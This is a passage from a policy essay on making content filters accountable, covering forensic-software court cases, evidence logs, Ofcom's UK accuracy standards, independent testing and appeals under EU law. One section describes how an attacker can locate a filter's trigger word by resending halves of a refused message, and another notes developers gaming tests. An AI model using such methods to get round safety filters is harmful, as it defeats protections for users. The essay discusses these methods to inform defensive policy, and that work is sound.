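Draeger, which makes the Alcotest breath tester, at first refused to disclose its code under any circumstances, according to Justice Hoens's opinion in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). The New Jersey Supreme Court ordered an independent software company to review the code, which would protect Draeger's secrets. When the two sides couldn't agree on a company, the court let each hire its own. The two reports conflicted, and ten more days of testimony followed.

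The review found few real errors, but one programming mistake could produce a wrong final figure when a driver's first two breath samples differed too much and the machine took a third. The state could correct past results only because the printout also listed the separate readings for every sample. The court ordered it to recalculate the results of all three-sample tests and required future software to print its version number on every report.

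A murder case raised the same question about DNA software. TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program, estimates whether a suspect's DNA is part of a mixture from several people. The company's founder said the 170,000 lines of code would take about eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The company offered to let the defence expert inspect the code under supervision, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic fine of $1 million for a breach. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division ordered proper access under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A defendant must first show a specific need for access. The judge then weighs the expert support for the request, how specific the request is, how well an order could protect the company, and anything else particular to the case.

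The prosecution had cited 36 validation studies, but the court replied that none had tested whether the code correctly implemented the published method, and that the founder had written six of the seven peer-reviewed ones. According to Upturn, a group that filed a brief, the version used in the case was newer than every study. The judges were also influenced by the example of FST, a New York City program that had passed validation studies. A later code review found an undisclosed step that dropped some data from FST's calculations and led it to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

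The case for code review is weaker for STRmix, another program the court cited. The judges acknowledged that testing, rather than code review, had first revealed its errors. STRmix (2021), a reply by the program's developers, says that some of the briefs described the software incorrectly.

In March 2026 a federal appeals court reached the opposite result on TrueAllele. Judge Bove's opinion in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026) holds that the prosecution could prove the program reliable without disclosing its code. The defence already had the algorithm and a log of code changes, and could have run the program on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. One of its experts had seen the code in an earlier case but identified no specific fault.

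Bove also accepted one study's false positive rate of 0.005% and the founder's estimate that the chance of error in this case was about one in 146 trillion. The second figure can't have come from counting mistakes, because by the rule of three that would take about 438 trillion comparisons without an error. It comes from the program's own statistics and doesn't account for ordinary mistakes such as a swapped sample.

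The two courts were answering somewhat different questions. The New Jersey court decided what a defendant could see before a hearing, under a test that depended on whether both computer scientists and DNA experts accepted the software. Bove decided whether the prosecution had shown enough under *Daubert*, and he thought acceptance by computer scientists was unnecessary.

For a filter, the package in *Anderson* is mostly the more useful one. A classifier's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned in training, so reading its code line by line would reveal very little about whether it mistakes novels for threats. Running it on well-chosen examples would reveal much more. But code review is the right tool for the ordinary software that turns a flag into a suspension, which is where Discord's bug was. An expert may still have to explain the results, as draft Rule 707 would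 ordinarily require in court.

### Whether reasons help people evade the filter

For companies, preventing evasion is a better argument for secrecy than protecting trade secrets, because an attacker can learn from a detailed explanation what to change. If a notice names the word that triggered a refusal, the attacker will use another word in the next attempt.

Withholding the reason for a refusal doesn't always protect a filter much, however. Someone whose 64-word message is refused can resend half of it, see whether that half is also refused, and keep halving the part that contains the trigger. If a single word is responsible, six tries will find it. Most classifiers react to combinations of words, which take longer to find, but an attacker can automate the search. Honest users, who don't know this is possible, get no explanation.

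Companies can reduce the risk by giving each audience only what it needs. The novelist's notice quotes her own message and cites a published rule, so it reveals little. A score would help an attacker far more, because it shows whether each rewording gets closer to the threshold. Companies can therefore limit scores, thresholds and word-by-word attributions to reviewers and auditors. The Digital Services Act already takes this approach to some extent. The user gets a full statement while the public database gets a reduced one, and the company names whoever reported the content only where strictly necessary.

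Telling users exactly what content was flagged isn't safe for every subject. If a notice quotes the sentence that made a question about a pathogen dangerous, it may confirm which laboratory step matters. An offender who learns which of his images matched a database can guess that the others aren't in it. Because attackers can be users too, a company has to assume that they will see anything it tells users. In these cases, it may have to withhold the flagged content and state only which rule it applied and what action it took.

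Someone outside the company should see the information withheld from the user, on the user's behalf and under terms like the protective order in *Pickett*. If every reviewer and auditor works for the company, limiting what each audience sees just keeps the information secret. The terms must also be workable, since an inspector limited to pen and paper would struggle to check a filter's logs.

The objection that explanations help attackers evade the filter is weakest for the actions that hurt users most, such as bans. An attacker whose request is refused can use an explanation in the next message, while a banned attacker first needs a new account. Giving only a brief explanation is therefore easier to justify for a refusal than for a ban.

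### The privacy cost of logs

An auditor can rerun a decision only if the log includes what the user wrote, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. Keeping only the flagged exchanges reduces the amount stored, but these contain the most alarming-looking messages, and in the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, about 98% of the flagged ones broke no rule. Hackers could steal the log, and lawyers could demand it in a lawsuit.

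Logs also protect users, because a company that deletes everything can't find or compensate the people its filter wronged. When New Jersey's courts dealt with a police officer's misconduct over the Alcotest breath test, the evidence included a 180-page spreadsheet of calibrations and solution changes for every machine in the state from 2008 to 2016, according to a 2024 decision by the New Jersey Supreme Court. Much of that spreadsheet's value came from facts about the machines. The equivalent for a filter would be its versions, thresholds, scores and actions, which a company can keep for years with much less risk to privacy than keeping the messages themselves.

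A company could sometimes delete the messages and keep a fingerprint of each one, a short code computed from the text that changes if any letter changes. If the user later contests the decision and supplies a saved copy, the company can compute the code again to confirm that the copy is genuine. The company should use a secret key to compute the codes, because otherwise someone who obtained them could guess short messages and check the guesses. The method fails if the user kept no copy, or if the filter reacted to search results that the user never saw.

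How long a company keeps the full text of a message should depend on the action it took. After a refusal with no further consequences, it could delete the text within days, apart from a small random sample for measuring errors. After a ban, it should keep the text until the time for appeals has passed. If a refusal counts toward a later ban, the company should remove the violation from the user's record when it deletes the text, because without the text nobody can check whether the violation was real.

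## Having the filter tested by someone else

Most published error rates for filters come from the companies that make or run the filters. Anthropic measured its own 0.05% refusal rate, and OpenAI estimated how much its new image classifier improved on the old one. These figures may be honest, but the company chose the test items, the measure and the threshold, and decided whether to publish. An outsider can audit the company's evidence, run a separate test on items the company has never seen, or accredit the company and keep retesting it.

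### Self-reported figures

A company that tests its own filter can use real traffic, which few outsiders see. It can also test every day at little cost, so it should catch most ordinary faults if it wants to.

Self-testing is also the easiest kind to manipulate. In a 2024 consultation, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gave the example of a test set with five illegal items and 95 harmless ones. A filter that catches all five illegal items but wrongly flags ten harmless ones is right 90% of the time, while a filter that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. A developer that published only this percentage, known as accuracy, could make a useless filter look better than one that catches every illegal item.

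A developer can also test on many datasets and publish only the best result. Ofcom cites research on machine-learning evaluations that describes "contamination, cherry-picking or misreporting". Contamination means that test items were also in the training data, which can happen without dishonesty when developers collect examples from the same public sources. Ofcom concluded that self-certification was unlikely to be a robust way to meet a standard. Regulators can act against false accuracy claims, but usually only after customers have relied on them.

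### Auditing the developer's evidence

An auditor asks for the records behind the figures: what the test items were, who labelled them, which version of the filter the developer ran, and how it chose the threshold. This exposes tests that are too small, results with no breakdown by language, and untested claims.

A developer can game an audit by writing better documents. If it knows the questions in advance, it can write a policy for each one, whether or not its engineers follow the policy. An auditor who never runs the filter will struggle to notice that someone has altered a table of results to make the filter look better.

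Britain has nevertheless chosen an audit for the first official standard of this kind. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice that requires a social media, messaging or search service to use accredited technology. This technology detects terrorism content shared publicly, or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content shared publicly or privately. To be accredited, a product must meet minimum standards of accuracy that the Secretary of State has approved.

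### The UK's minimum standards of accuracy

On 4 September 2026 the government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), following Ofcom's advice. Ofcom had released its draft on 8 May, in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), and the minister could change it before approving it. The draft has 16 objectives, grouped under four principles:

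| Principle | What the developer must show | Objectives | Weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Technical performance | thorough tests on suitable data, with reproducible results and a check against expert human judgement | 4 | 30% |
| Fairness | efforts to find and reduce bias, consistent data processing, and decisions that others can understand | 3 | 30% |
| Robustness | secure development, steady performance over time and across devices, recovery from failures, and resistance to attempts to fool the product | 5 | 30% |
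| Maintainability | sound management of updates, quality checks, stored data and customer feedback | 4 | 10% |

The "others" who must be able to understand the product's decisions are Ofcom and the companies likely to use it. The draft doesn't extend this requirement to people whose content the product flags.

Ofcom, or an assessor it appoints, asks several questions about each objective and grades the evidence. Robust and comprehensive evidence earns 5 points, and evidence with notable limitations earns 1. Missing evidence earns 0, as does evidence that appears misleading or inaccurate. The score for an objective is

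$$100\times\frac{\text{sum of the grades}}{5\times\text{number of questions}}$$

Each principle's score comes from the same formula, applied to all the questions under that principle. To be accredited, a product needs at least 80 on the performance metrics objective, 40 on every other objective, 60 on each principle, and 60 overall.

Ofcom has published illustrative questions, five of which concern performance metrics. They ask about the product's overall results, its hardest cases, its performance over a long period, the effect of input such as low-resolution images, and its confidence scores. With five questions, the possible results include these:

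| Grades | Points out of 25 | Score | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 21 | 84 | Pass |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 20 | 80 | Pass |
| 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 17 | 68 | Fail |

The scoring is strict about half-finished evidence, which earns 1 point instead of 5. If no answer earns 0 and a share *s* of them earn 5, the score is 20 + 80*s*. A developer therefore needs full marks on three quarters of the questions to reach 80, half to reach 60 and a quarter to reach 40.

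The middle row is more worrying. A product can score 0 on one of the five questions and still pass. Going by the marks alone, that could be the question about overall results, where the developer has to report its false positive rate. An assessor would probably object, since the objective itself requires an evaluation of that rate, but it would be simpler to make the question compulsory.

A grade of 1 on that question is more plausible. It describes a developer that tested its product on limited data, while full marks require independent verification. With 5s on the other four questions, the developer would pass at 84. (It would still need some outside confirmation, because full marks on hard cases also call for independent evaluations.)

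The mark of 40 for the other objectives is low. Two 5s and three 0s are enough to reach it, so a developer could offer nothing on three of the five questions about attempts to fool its product. It would have to make up the points elsewhere to reach 60 for robustness.

The overall mark can't fail a product that has passed every principle, because a weighted average of four scores of at least 60 is itself at least 60:

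$$0.3(60)+0.3(60)+0.3(60)+0.1(60)=60$$

Ofcom's 2024 proposals required a product to score at least 50 on each principle and 60 overall, so a product could pass every principle and still fail. Ofcom later raised the minimum for each principle to 60. Any product that meets those minimums also scores at least 60 overall, so the overall mark and the weights used to calculate it no longer affect which products pass.

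Some developers never see the data behind their products, partly because possessing abuse images is usually a crime. If a developer has a valid reason for lacking evidence on bias or data processing, the assessor leaves those questions out of the score. The fairness score could then depend entirely on whether Ofcom and customers understand the product's decisions, even if nobody has checked the product for bias.

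### No maximum false positive rate

The draft requires a developer to report its filter's false positive rate but sets no limit on that rate. The grades measure the quality of the evidence, so a large, careful, independently verified study could earn full marks even if it showed that the filter wrongly flags 5% of permitted items. On the 10 million exchanges in the earlier example, that rate would produce about 500,000 wrong flags.

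The developer must also have used its results to decide that the product suits its intended setting. An assessor might not accept that decision at 5%, but neither side would have an agreed figure to support its position.

In its 2024 consultation, Ofcom considered and rejected fixed thresholds, such as requiring 95% of flags to be correct and 75% of illegal content to be caught. The right figures depend on how a service will use the product, particularly on whether people review the flags. The minister might need to set separate figures for every combination of product, harm and setting. A product can also catch 75% of illegal content in one dataset and much less in another. Developers had reached no consensus on what was good enough, so a threshold might exclude every product or admit poor ones.

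These are good arguments against a single figure for the share of correct flags, because that share changes with the prevalence of prohibited items. They are weaker against a ceiling on the false positive rate, which depends on the mix of permitted items but not on the number of prohibited ones. Applicants already state on Ofcom's illustrative application form whether people will review all, some or none of what the product detects. A ceiling could be looser for products where a person reviews every flag and much stricter for those that remove content automatically.

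Ofcom also considered setting thresholds by comparing each product with similar ones. This would keep up with technical progress, but it doesn't help a user whose photograph is wrongly flagged that rival products are worse. There might also be few similar products to compare. Ofcom suggested ten priority testing categories, and the consultancy PUBLIC projected 40 to 80 applicants per accreditation period in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), an average of only four to eight products per category.

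### Independent testing on held-back data

In an independent test, someone other than the developer runs the filter on items the developer has never seen. This catches inflated figures and filters that have learned the developer's test set. If every filter is tested on the same items, their results can also be compared.

The test is only as good as its data. Ofcom worked out rules for test data in 2024, in case it adopted independent testing:

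- The illegal items carry labels for the kind of harm.
- The harmless items reflect what a service would really process, with extra "near-neighbours", such as legal pornography in a test for child abuse material or religious content in a test for terrorism.
- Harmless items may outnumber illegal ones, as they do in use, but the test includes more illegal items than real traffic would, to measure how many the product catches.
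- The tester draws samples from each part of a large collection and doesn't normally reveal which collections it used.
- Staff check at least a random sample of the data for quality, and update the collection as people's behaviour changes.

The near-neighbours deal with spectrum bias, provided the tester reports them separately. The random check needs a large sample, by the rule of three.

Keeping test data secret is hardest for abuse images, because the police and a few other bodies hold most of the lawful collections, and developers may have trained their products on much of the same material. Ofcom suggested testing on data collected after the developer submits its product. The product could not have been trained on that data unless the same images were already circulating.

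Developers can still game a secret test by taking it repeatedly. If a bad product has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits ten slightly different versions has a 40% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent. A tester should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish the failures. A developer could also submit a carefully tuned version and sell another, or build a product that behaves differently when tested, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

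### Why Ofcom chose an audit

By May 2026 Ofcom had dropped independent testing from its advice. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) describes this as a rejection "for now", over legal, technical and cost concerns. PUBLIC had estimated the costs as follows:

| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Audit alone | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
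| Audit and independent testing | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Much of the extra money would pay for secure computers and lawful access to test data. The sums are substantial for an accreditation scheme, but small for a power that could impose automatic scanning on services with millions of users.

Ofcom's stronger concern is that developers don't have to apply. Costly tests might put them off, and if no product is accredited, Ofcom can't order anyone to use one. It therefore aimed for standards that were, in the words of its impact assessment, "no higher than is necessary". Ofcom thought that if no product met them, probably none of the applicants' products was accurate enough. That would be a fair conclusion after a performance test, but failing an audit might mean only that the developers kept poor records.

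The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime in Britain, told Ofcom that testing products on the same data, including real abuse images, could build trust. It also asked for explicit proportions of illegal and harmless items. Videntifier, which makes software for matching known images, suggested a standard test database. Ofcom replied that even with a compulsory dataset, it would have no straightforward way of knowing whether developers had run their tests honestly or used processing that artificially improved the results.

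That is a good reason not to let developers run the test themselves, but it applies equally to the figures that Ofcom's audit accepts. The obvious remedy is to have someone else run the product.

A reasonable compromise would be to start with a test of false positives, the error that most affects innocent users. The test could use harmless images and text, which raise far fewer legal problems than abuse material. It would leave out some items that closely resemble abuse material but that nobody can lawfully share. It also couldn't show whether the product catches any abuse material, so the audit would still have to cover false negatives.

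### Leaving deployment until later

Ofcom accredits a product before it knows which service might use it. It therefore leaves questions about a particular service until it considers giving that service a notice to use accredited technology. First, it must obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the service and hear its response. It must also consider how prevalent the illegal content is, how the notice would affect free expression and privacy, and whether something less intrusive would work. The notice can last up to 36 months.

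Several of those who responded to the consultation wanted these questions answered earlier, for different reasons:

- X asked for continuous evaluation, including on X itself. It also objected to accrediting anything for encrypted services, because it believes nobody can scan for specific content there without compromising the encryption.
- The NCA suggested that assessors may need to examine the whole process, since a service often combines several tools.
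- Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, which campaign for civil liberties, wanted a human rights impact assessment as part of accreditation.
- Supporters of an Open Rights Group campaign wanted Ofcom to score the dangers that scanning itself creates. One is that attackers might rebuild abuse images from the codes that software uses to recognise them.

Ofcom is right that an accuracy test can't settle whether anyone should scan private messages. That depends on the service, the content and the alternatives, and even a very accurate product could be an unjustified intrusion.

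X and the NCA have a better case on accuracy, since some of the trouble at Discord and in British policing came after the match. Ofcom says that before issuing a notice it will consider whether independent compatibility testing is appropriate, but it hasn't promised to require it. So it could, in principle, order a service to use a product that nobody had independently tested on that service's content. The two-stage design makes sense only if the second stage always includes such a test.

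The same gap affects the lists of known images that many products depend on. One respondent pointed to multiple false positives in these lists. Ofcom expects to deal with this at the notice stage too, when it can specify which list a service must use.

Cyacomb, another maker of detection software, suggested accrediting image matching as a general method instead of examining every product. Ofcom refused because it wants evidence that each developer has checked its own product. This requirement matches the English forensic code's rule for laboratories that adopt a method developed elsewhere.

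Google was more concerned about the assessors. It wanted any outside body to prove that it had no ties to developers of detection technology and could keep their methods secret, since a leak would help offenders. The NCA similarly asked for checks on conflicts of interest. Ofcom agreed that these points mattered, but by May it hadn't decided whether to do the assessments itself.

It also hadn't settled what happens when a developer updates its product. PUBLIC mentions a proposed accreditation period of four years. A filter retrained every month would go through 48 versions in that time. One option is to accredit a specific version and require a new accreditation for any significant update, while the old version stays accredited. That protects against untested changes, but it could leave services using outdated software, as happened to the British police with their face-matching program.

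### Accreditation and proficiency tests in laboratories

Forensic laboratories have a longer-established system. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body sends assessors to check a laboratory's staff, equipment, records, impartiality and method validation, and then accredits it for a specific list of tests. The assessors return regularly, and between visits the laboratory has to compare its results with those of other laboratories, usually through proficiency tests, in which an outside provider sends samples with known answers.

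Repeated checks catch things that a single test of a method can't, such as a badly maintained machine, a new employee's mistakes or a tendency to swap samples. For a filter, they would cover the reviewers and the software that suspends accounts as well as the classifier.

Laboratories can game proficiency tests too. Analysts who know they are being tested may take extra care or ask a colleague, and laboratories can choose an easy test. PCAST quoted the president of a leading American test provider as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community." The tests are often small, and a laboratory that gets all 20 samples right could still have an error rate of nearly 14%.

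Accreditation also doesn't prove that a method is accurate enough. Accredited laboratories were comparing bullets and cartridge cases when PCAST found only one suitably designed study of the practice.

In a blind test, whoever is being tested can't take extra care with the test cases. American federal agencies must mix blind samples into the urine specimens they send for drug testing, so the laboratory can't tell which results someone will check. An outside tester could do the same with a filter by opening ordinary accounts and sending permitted messages that come close to breaking a rule, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. It could send thousands a month, follow any suspension through to the appeal, and publish the number of wrong decisions with an upper limit on the true error rate.

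The company would have to agree not to treat the tester's accounts as abusive after the test. It might also learn to recognise those accounts and handle them differently, much as Volkswagen's cars changed their emissions when they detected a test. Recruiting consenting users with established accounts would make the test harder to recognise. Testing for harmful content that the filter misses needs more care, because a tester can't lawfully upload abuse images without special authority.

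### Could the UK standard work for AI models?

Many of Ofcom's questions would suit a chatbot filter. Ofcom asks for results by language and type of content, an analysis of the hardest cases, evidence covering a year or more, and a procedure for uncertain decisions. Most companies have published less than this about their filters.

The draft would not be enough as a pass mark, though. Ofcom designed it to decide which products can be considered for a notice, and stresses that accreditation isn't an endorsement. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, had hoped for something like a recognised safety mark. An AI company could easily present a pass as such a mark, and users might wrongly conclude that an official body had found the company's bans reliable.

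The draft also assumes that the filter is a separate product and that it looks for content defined by criminal offences. AI companies enforce many rules they wrote themselves, so an assessor would first need the policy and the reference standard. Some of their filters, such as Anthropic's 2026 system, are partly built into the model they protect, so there is no separate product to accredit.

Most importantly, a standard for AI filters would have to name the action that follows a flag, whereas the draft uses the same pass marks regardless of the action. A usable version would keep Ofcom's questions and set error limits for each action, like those suggested earlier for groups of users. Someone outside the company would have to run the test on held-back items from the company's production traffic.

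### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Few outsiders could run such a test without access to private conversations, but two AI companies have begun giving assessors internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

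In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compared its outside testing arrangement to resident bank examiners. The access may be similar, but bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. An AI company that decides which subjects are in scope can influence the findings without editing the report. Outsiders can't easily judge redactions, so a report should at least say where the company made them and why. The company shouldn't redact error counts, since they reveal very little about how to evade a filter.

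If the scope covered bans, an assessor could draw 300 at random and have trained reviewers examine each one. At ten minutes a case, this would take about 50 hours. If all 300 proved correct, the share of wrongful bans would probably be below 1%, which neither company's appeal figures can show.

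## Hearing appeals

Testing can establish how often a filter is wrong, but restoring a particular user's account requires reviewing the case again. At some large platforms, software now often does this review too.

### Meta and Google in 2026

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would rely more on AI to judge which accounts break its rules and to handle the appeals. That month it flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. She and her husband used the accounts, which had almost a million followers, to run a business teaching English. Constantin, retelling a New York Times investigation, reports that an automated process rejected her appeal a week later and that she could not request another review.

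Athenia Rodney, who runs the community group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened.

*A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) draws on Canadian news reports about Jasmine Ault of Toronto, whose Facebook account Meta banned. Meta told her only that the account "doesn't follow our rules". When she appealed in September, Meta closed her case within minutes and barred her from appealing again. She paid $14.99 for a subscription that she believed included human support, but got another chatbot. Nobody outside Meta knows why it banned her, so the ban may have been justified, but she had no way to answer it.

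Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools banned the five accounts the Times asked about. The 13% figure is relative, so it doesn't show how many mistakes remain. It is also a weak argument for automating appeals, because an appeal adds little if it repeats the original decision's mistakes.

Google's mistaken suspension of the developer Noah in November ended much better. He got his account back within a day, but by then millions of people had seen his post and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised a fix. Sharma points out that most people in his position have only the appeal form. Google is now expanding verification by text message so that more users can recover accounts themselves. This helps when Google is wrong about who is using an account, but it wouldn't help someone whose photograph a filter had misread.

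### A working procedure

A fair procedure for suspensions and bans should produce the same result for people without a journalist or a viral post. It could work like this:

1. The company sends a notice that identifies the content, the rule and the action, like the crime novelist's notice, and explains how to appeal.
2. The user replies in their own words and attaches evidence. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals don't appear to allow this, as RTÉ reported.
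3. A person who had no part in the first decision reads the whole conversation and the user's reply, and reaches a provisional view before seeing the score or the first verdict.
4. The company answers within a fixed time, say three days for a suspension and two weeks for a ban. If it misses the deadline, the account comes back, unless a senior member of staff records a specific risk of serious harm.
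5. The answer deals with the points the user made. New evidence allows a second appeal.
6. If the user wins, the company restores the account and corrects every record of the violation.

Users should keep some access to their accounts while they appeal. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, people whose consumer accounts are banned for breaking the company's usage policy can still log in to export their data and reach the appeal form.

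Reopening an account isn't enough if the records behind the decision stay uncorrected. When a Romanian user contested a TikTok suspension for hate speech, an outside body recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike, and TikTok did both. Had the strike remained, it would have counted toward the next ban. Parents or other platforms that received an alert also need a correction, as do any linked services. Another developer, Ed Andersen, said that a freeze on his Google Payments account stopped his advertising income and then led to his YouTube channel being suspended from its revenue programme.

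When one fault has caused many wrongful bans, the company shouldn't wait for appeals. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained that people were losing appeals after a bug had closed accounts. A reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and asked anyone still affected to file a support ticket. The company should be able to identify those accounts from its logs.

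Reviewing only appeals would take far fewer people than reviewing every ban, which matters because companies may object to the cost of human review. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At the ten minutes a case assumed earlier, reviewing them would take about 46 people a day, compared with about 1,300 for all 11.4 million of its bans in those months.

### Who should prove what

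Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing some evidence from the burden of persuading whoever decides. An appeal should put only the first on the user:

| Stage | Who bears the burden | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | Company | A violation is probable enough to justify a ban |
| When the user appeals | User | A specific reason to doubt the decision |
| At the review | Company | A violation is still probable enough, given the user's reply |
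| If someone hijacked the account | User | The account is theirs |

The user has to prove that they own the account, because a company that returned accounts on request would give many of them to thieves. If the content or the log is missing, the company should lose the appeal, since it chose what to keep.

How much a reply should count depends on the filter, which is why the validation results belong in the file. Suppose that 80% of wrongly flagged users can give an explanation that fits the facts, such as an uploaded manuscript, and that 20% of real violators can invent one equally good. Let *P* be the filter's positive predictive value. The odds of a violation after such an explanation are

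$$\frac{P}{1-P}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}$$

| Share of flags that are correct | Probability of a violation after a plausible explanation |
|---:|---:|
| 27% | 8% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 96% |

If the threshold for a ban is 90%, only a ban based on the 99% filter still meets it after the reviewer considers the explanation. A reviewer who doesn't know that the filter is right only 27% of the time may treat its flag as nearly conclusive and dismiss the novelist's manuscript as an excuse. The accuracy figure in the case file should be for the same filter version, language, kind of content and range of scores as the case.

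A bare denial counts for much less, because guilty users also deny it. But the company still has to meet its burden of proof, and 27% is too low to meet it.

### Whether reviewers defer to the software

A human reviewer is a safeguard only if they sometimes disagree with the filter. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

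People may defer to other people as much as they do to algorithms. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. The mammography study had no human adviser for comparison, so the two results don't conflict. The Dutch finding suggests that the first reviewer's verdict should be hidden from the second reviewer, along with the score.

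A company can measure how much reviewers defer to the filter by adding old cases with known answers to their queue, each with an incorrect flag. If reviewers reverse 36 of 60 of these mistaken bans, they catch about 60% of the mistakes. The company should also include justified bans, because a reviewer who reversed every ban would score 100% on the mistaken ones.

### Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act

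European law already requires parts of this procedure from online platforms. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives users at least six months to complain about a removal or suspension, free of charge. If the complaint has sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". If Ault lived in Europe, her experience would be hard to reconcile with that rule. However, the wording is loose enough that one employee could supervise thousands of automated decisions without reading the complaints.

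Under Article 21, a user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and if the user wins, the platform covers the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, published by the Czech telecoms regulator (CTU). The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. The user can still go to court.

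Users often win, both in platforms' internal appeals and before out-of-court bodies. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the first two years of the Digital Services Act. For the second half of 2025 alone, Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% from the largest platforms' reports. In the same six months, out-of-court bodies decided 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5% of them.

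That last figure probably says more about missing files than about bad decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, separates the two:

| Decisions by Appeals Centre Europe | Number |
|---|---:|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

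Counting everything, users won 88% of the time. Where the body could review the content, they won 59%.

Appeals against suspensions fared worst, with platforms supplying the relevant content in fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 cases within the centre's scope. People had sent it more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts. Sometimes the platforms said they couldn't find the post, and sometimes they sent only the user's profile text. Where they did supply the content, the centre overturned about 35% of the suspensions. The centre also doesn't take cases about hacked accounts or child abuse material, so a European in Rodney's position would have had to look elsewhere.

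A default win is the right rule when the company can't produce its evidence, but it is worth little if the platform ignores it. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report how often platforms ended up handling content as User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, had recommended. The rate approached 90% for TikTok and was around 13% for Meta's platforms. (Two of the article's writers work for User Rights.)

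Someone whom an AI company bans over a private conversation may have neither right under Articles 20 and 21 of the EU Digital Services Act. Those articles apply to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and much of what a chatbot does falls outside that definition. The Act covers only some features of Claude.ai, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI accepts that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) list the duties they expect from January 2027, which include risk assessments, audits and access for researchers, but not appeals.

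### When a score is itself a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies beyond platforms. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

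The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score was already an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Otherwise, the agency wouldn't owe the applicant an explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

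A firm that sells moderation scores to small platforms could be in SCHUFA's position if its customers ban nearly everyone above a threshold. Telling customers to treat the scores as signals may not protect the firm, since the court looked at what the banks did with the score. The comparison is closer for a score that rates how dangerous a user is than for one that rates a single message. A ban that closes a user's business probably affects them significantly, but refusing to answer one question probably doesn't.

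The court also did not decide whether a decision is still "solely" automated when a company employee approves almost every flag. Its concern about gaps suggests that a decision with only token approval should still count as solely automated. A company could provide evidence on this question by recording how often its reviewers disagree with the filter.

Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise draft among member states appeared to drop the amendment. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and now have to negotiate the final text.

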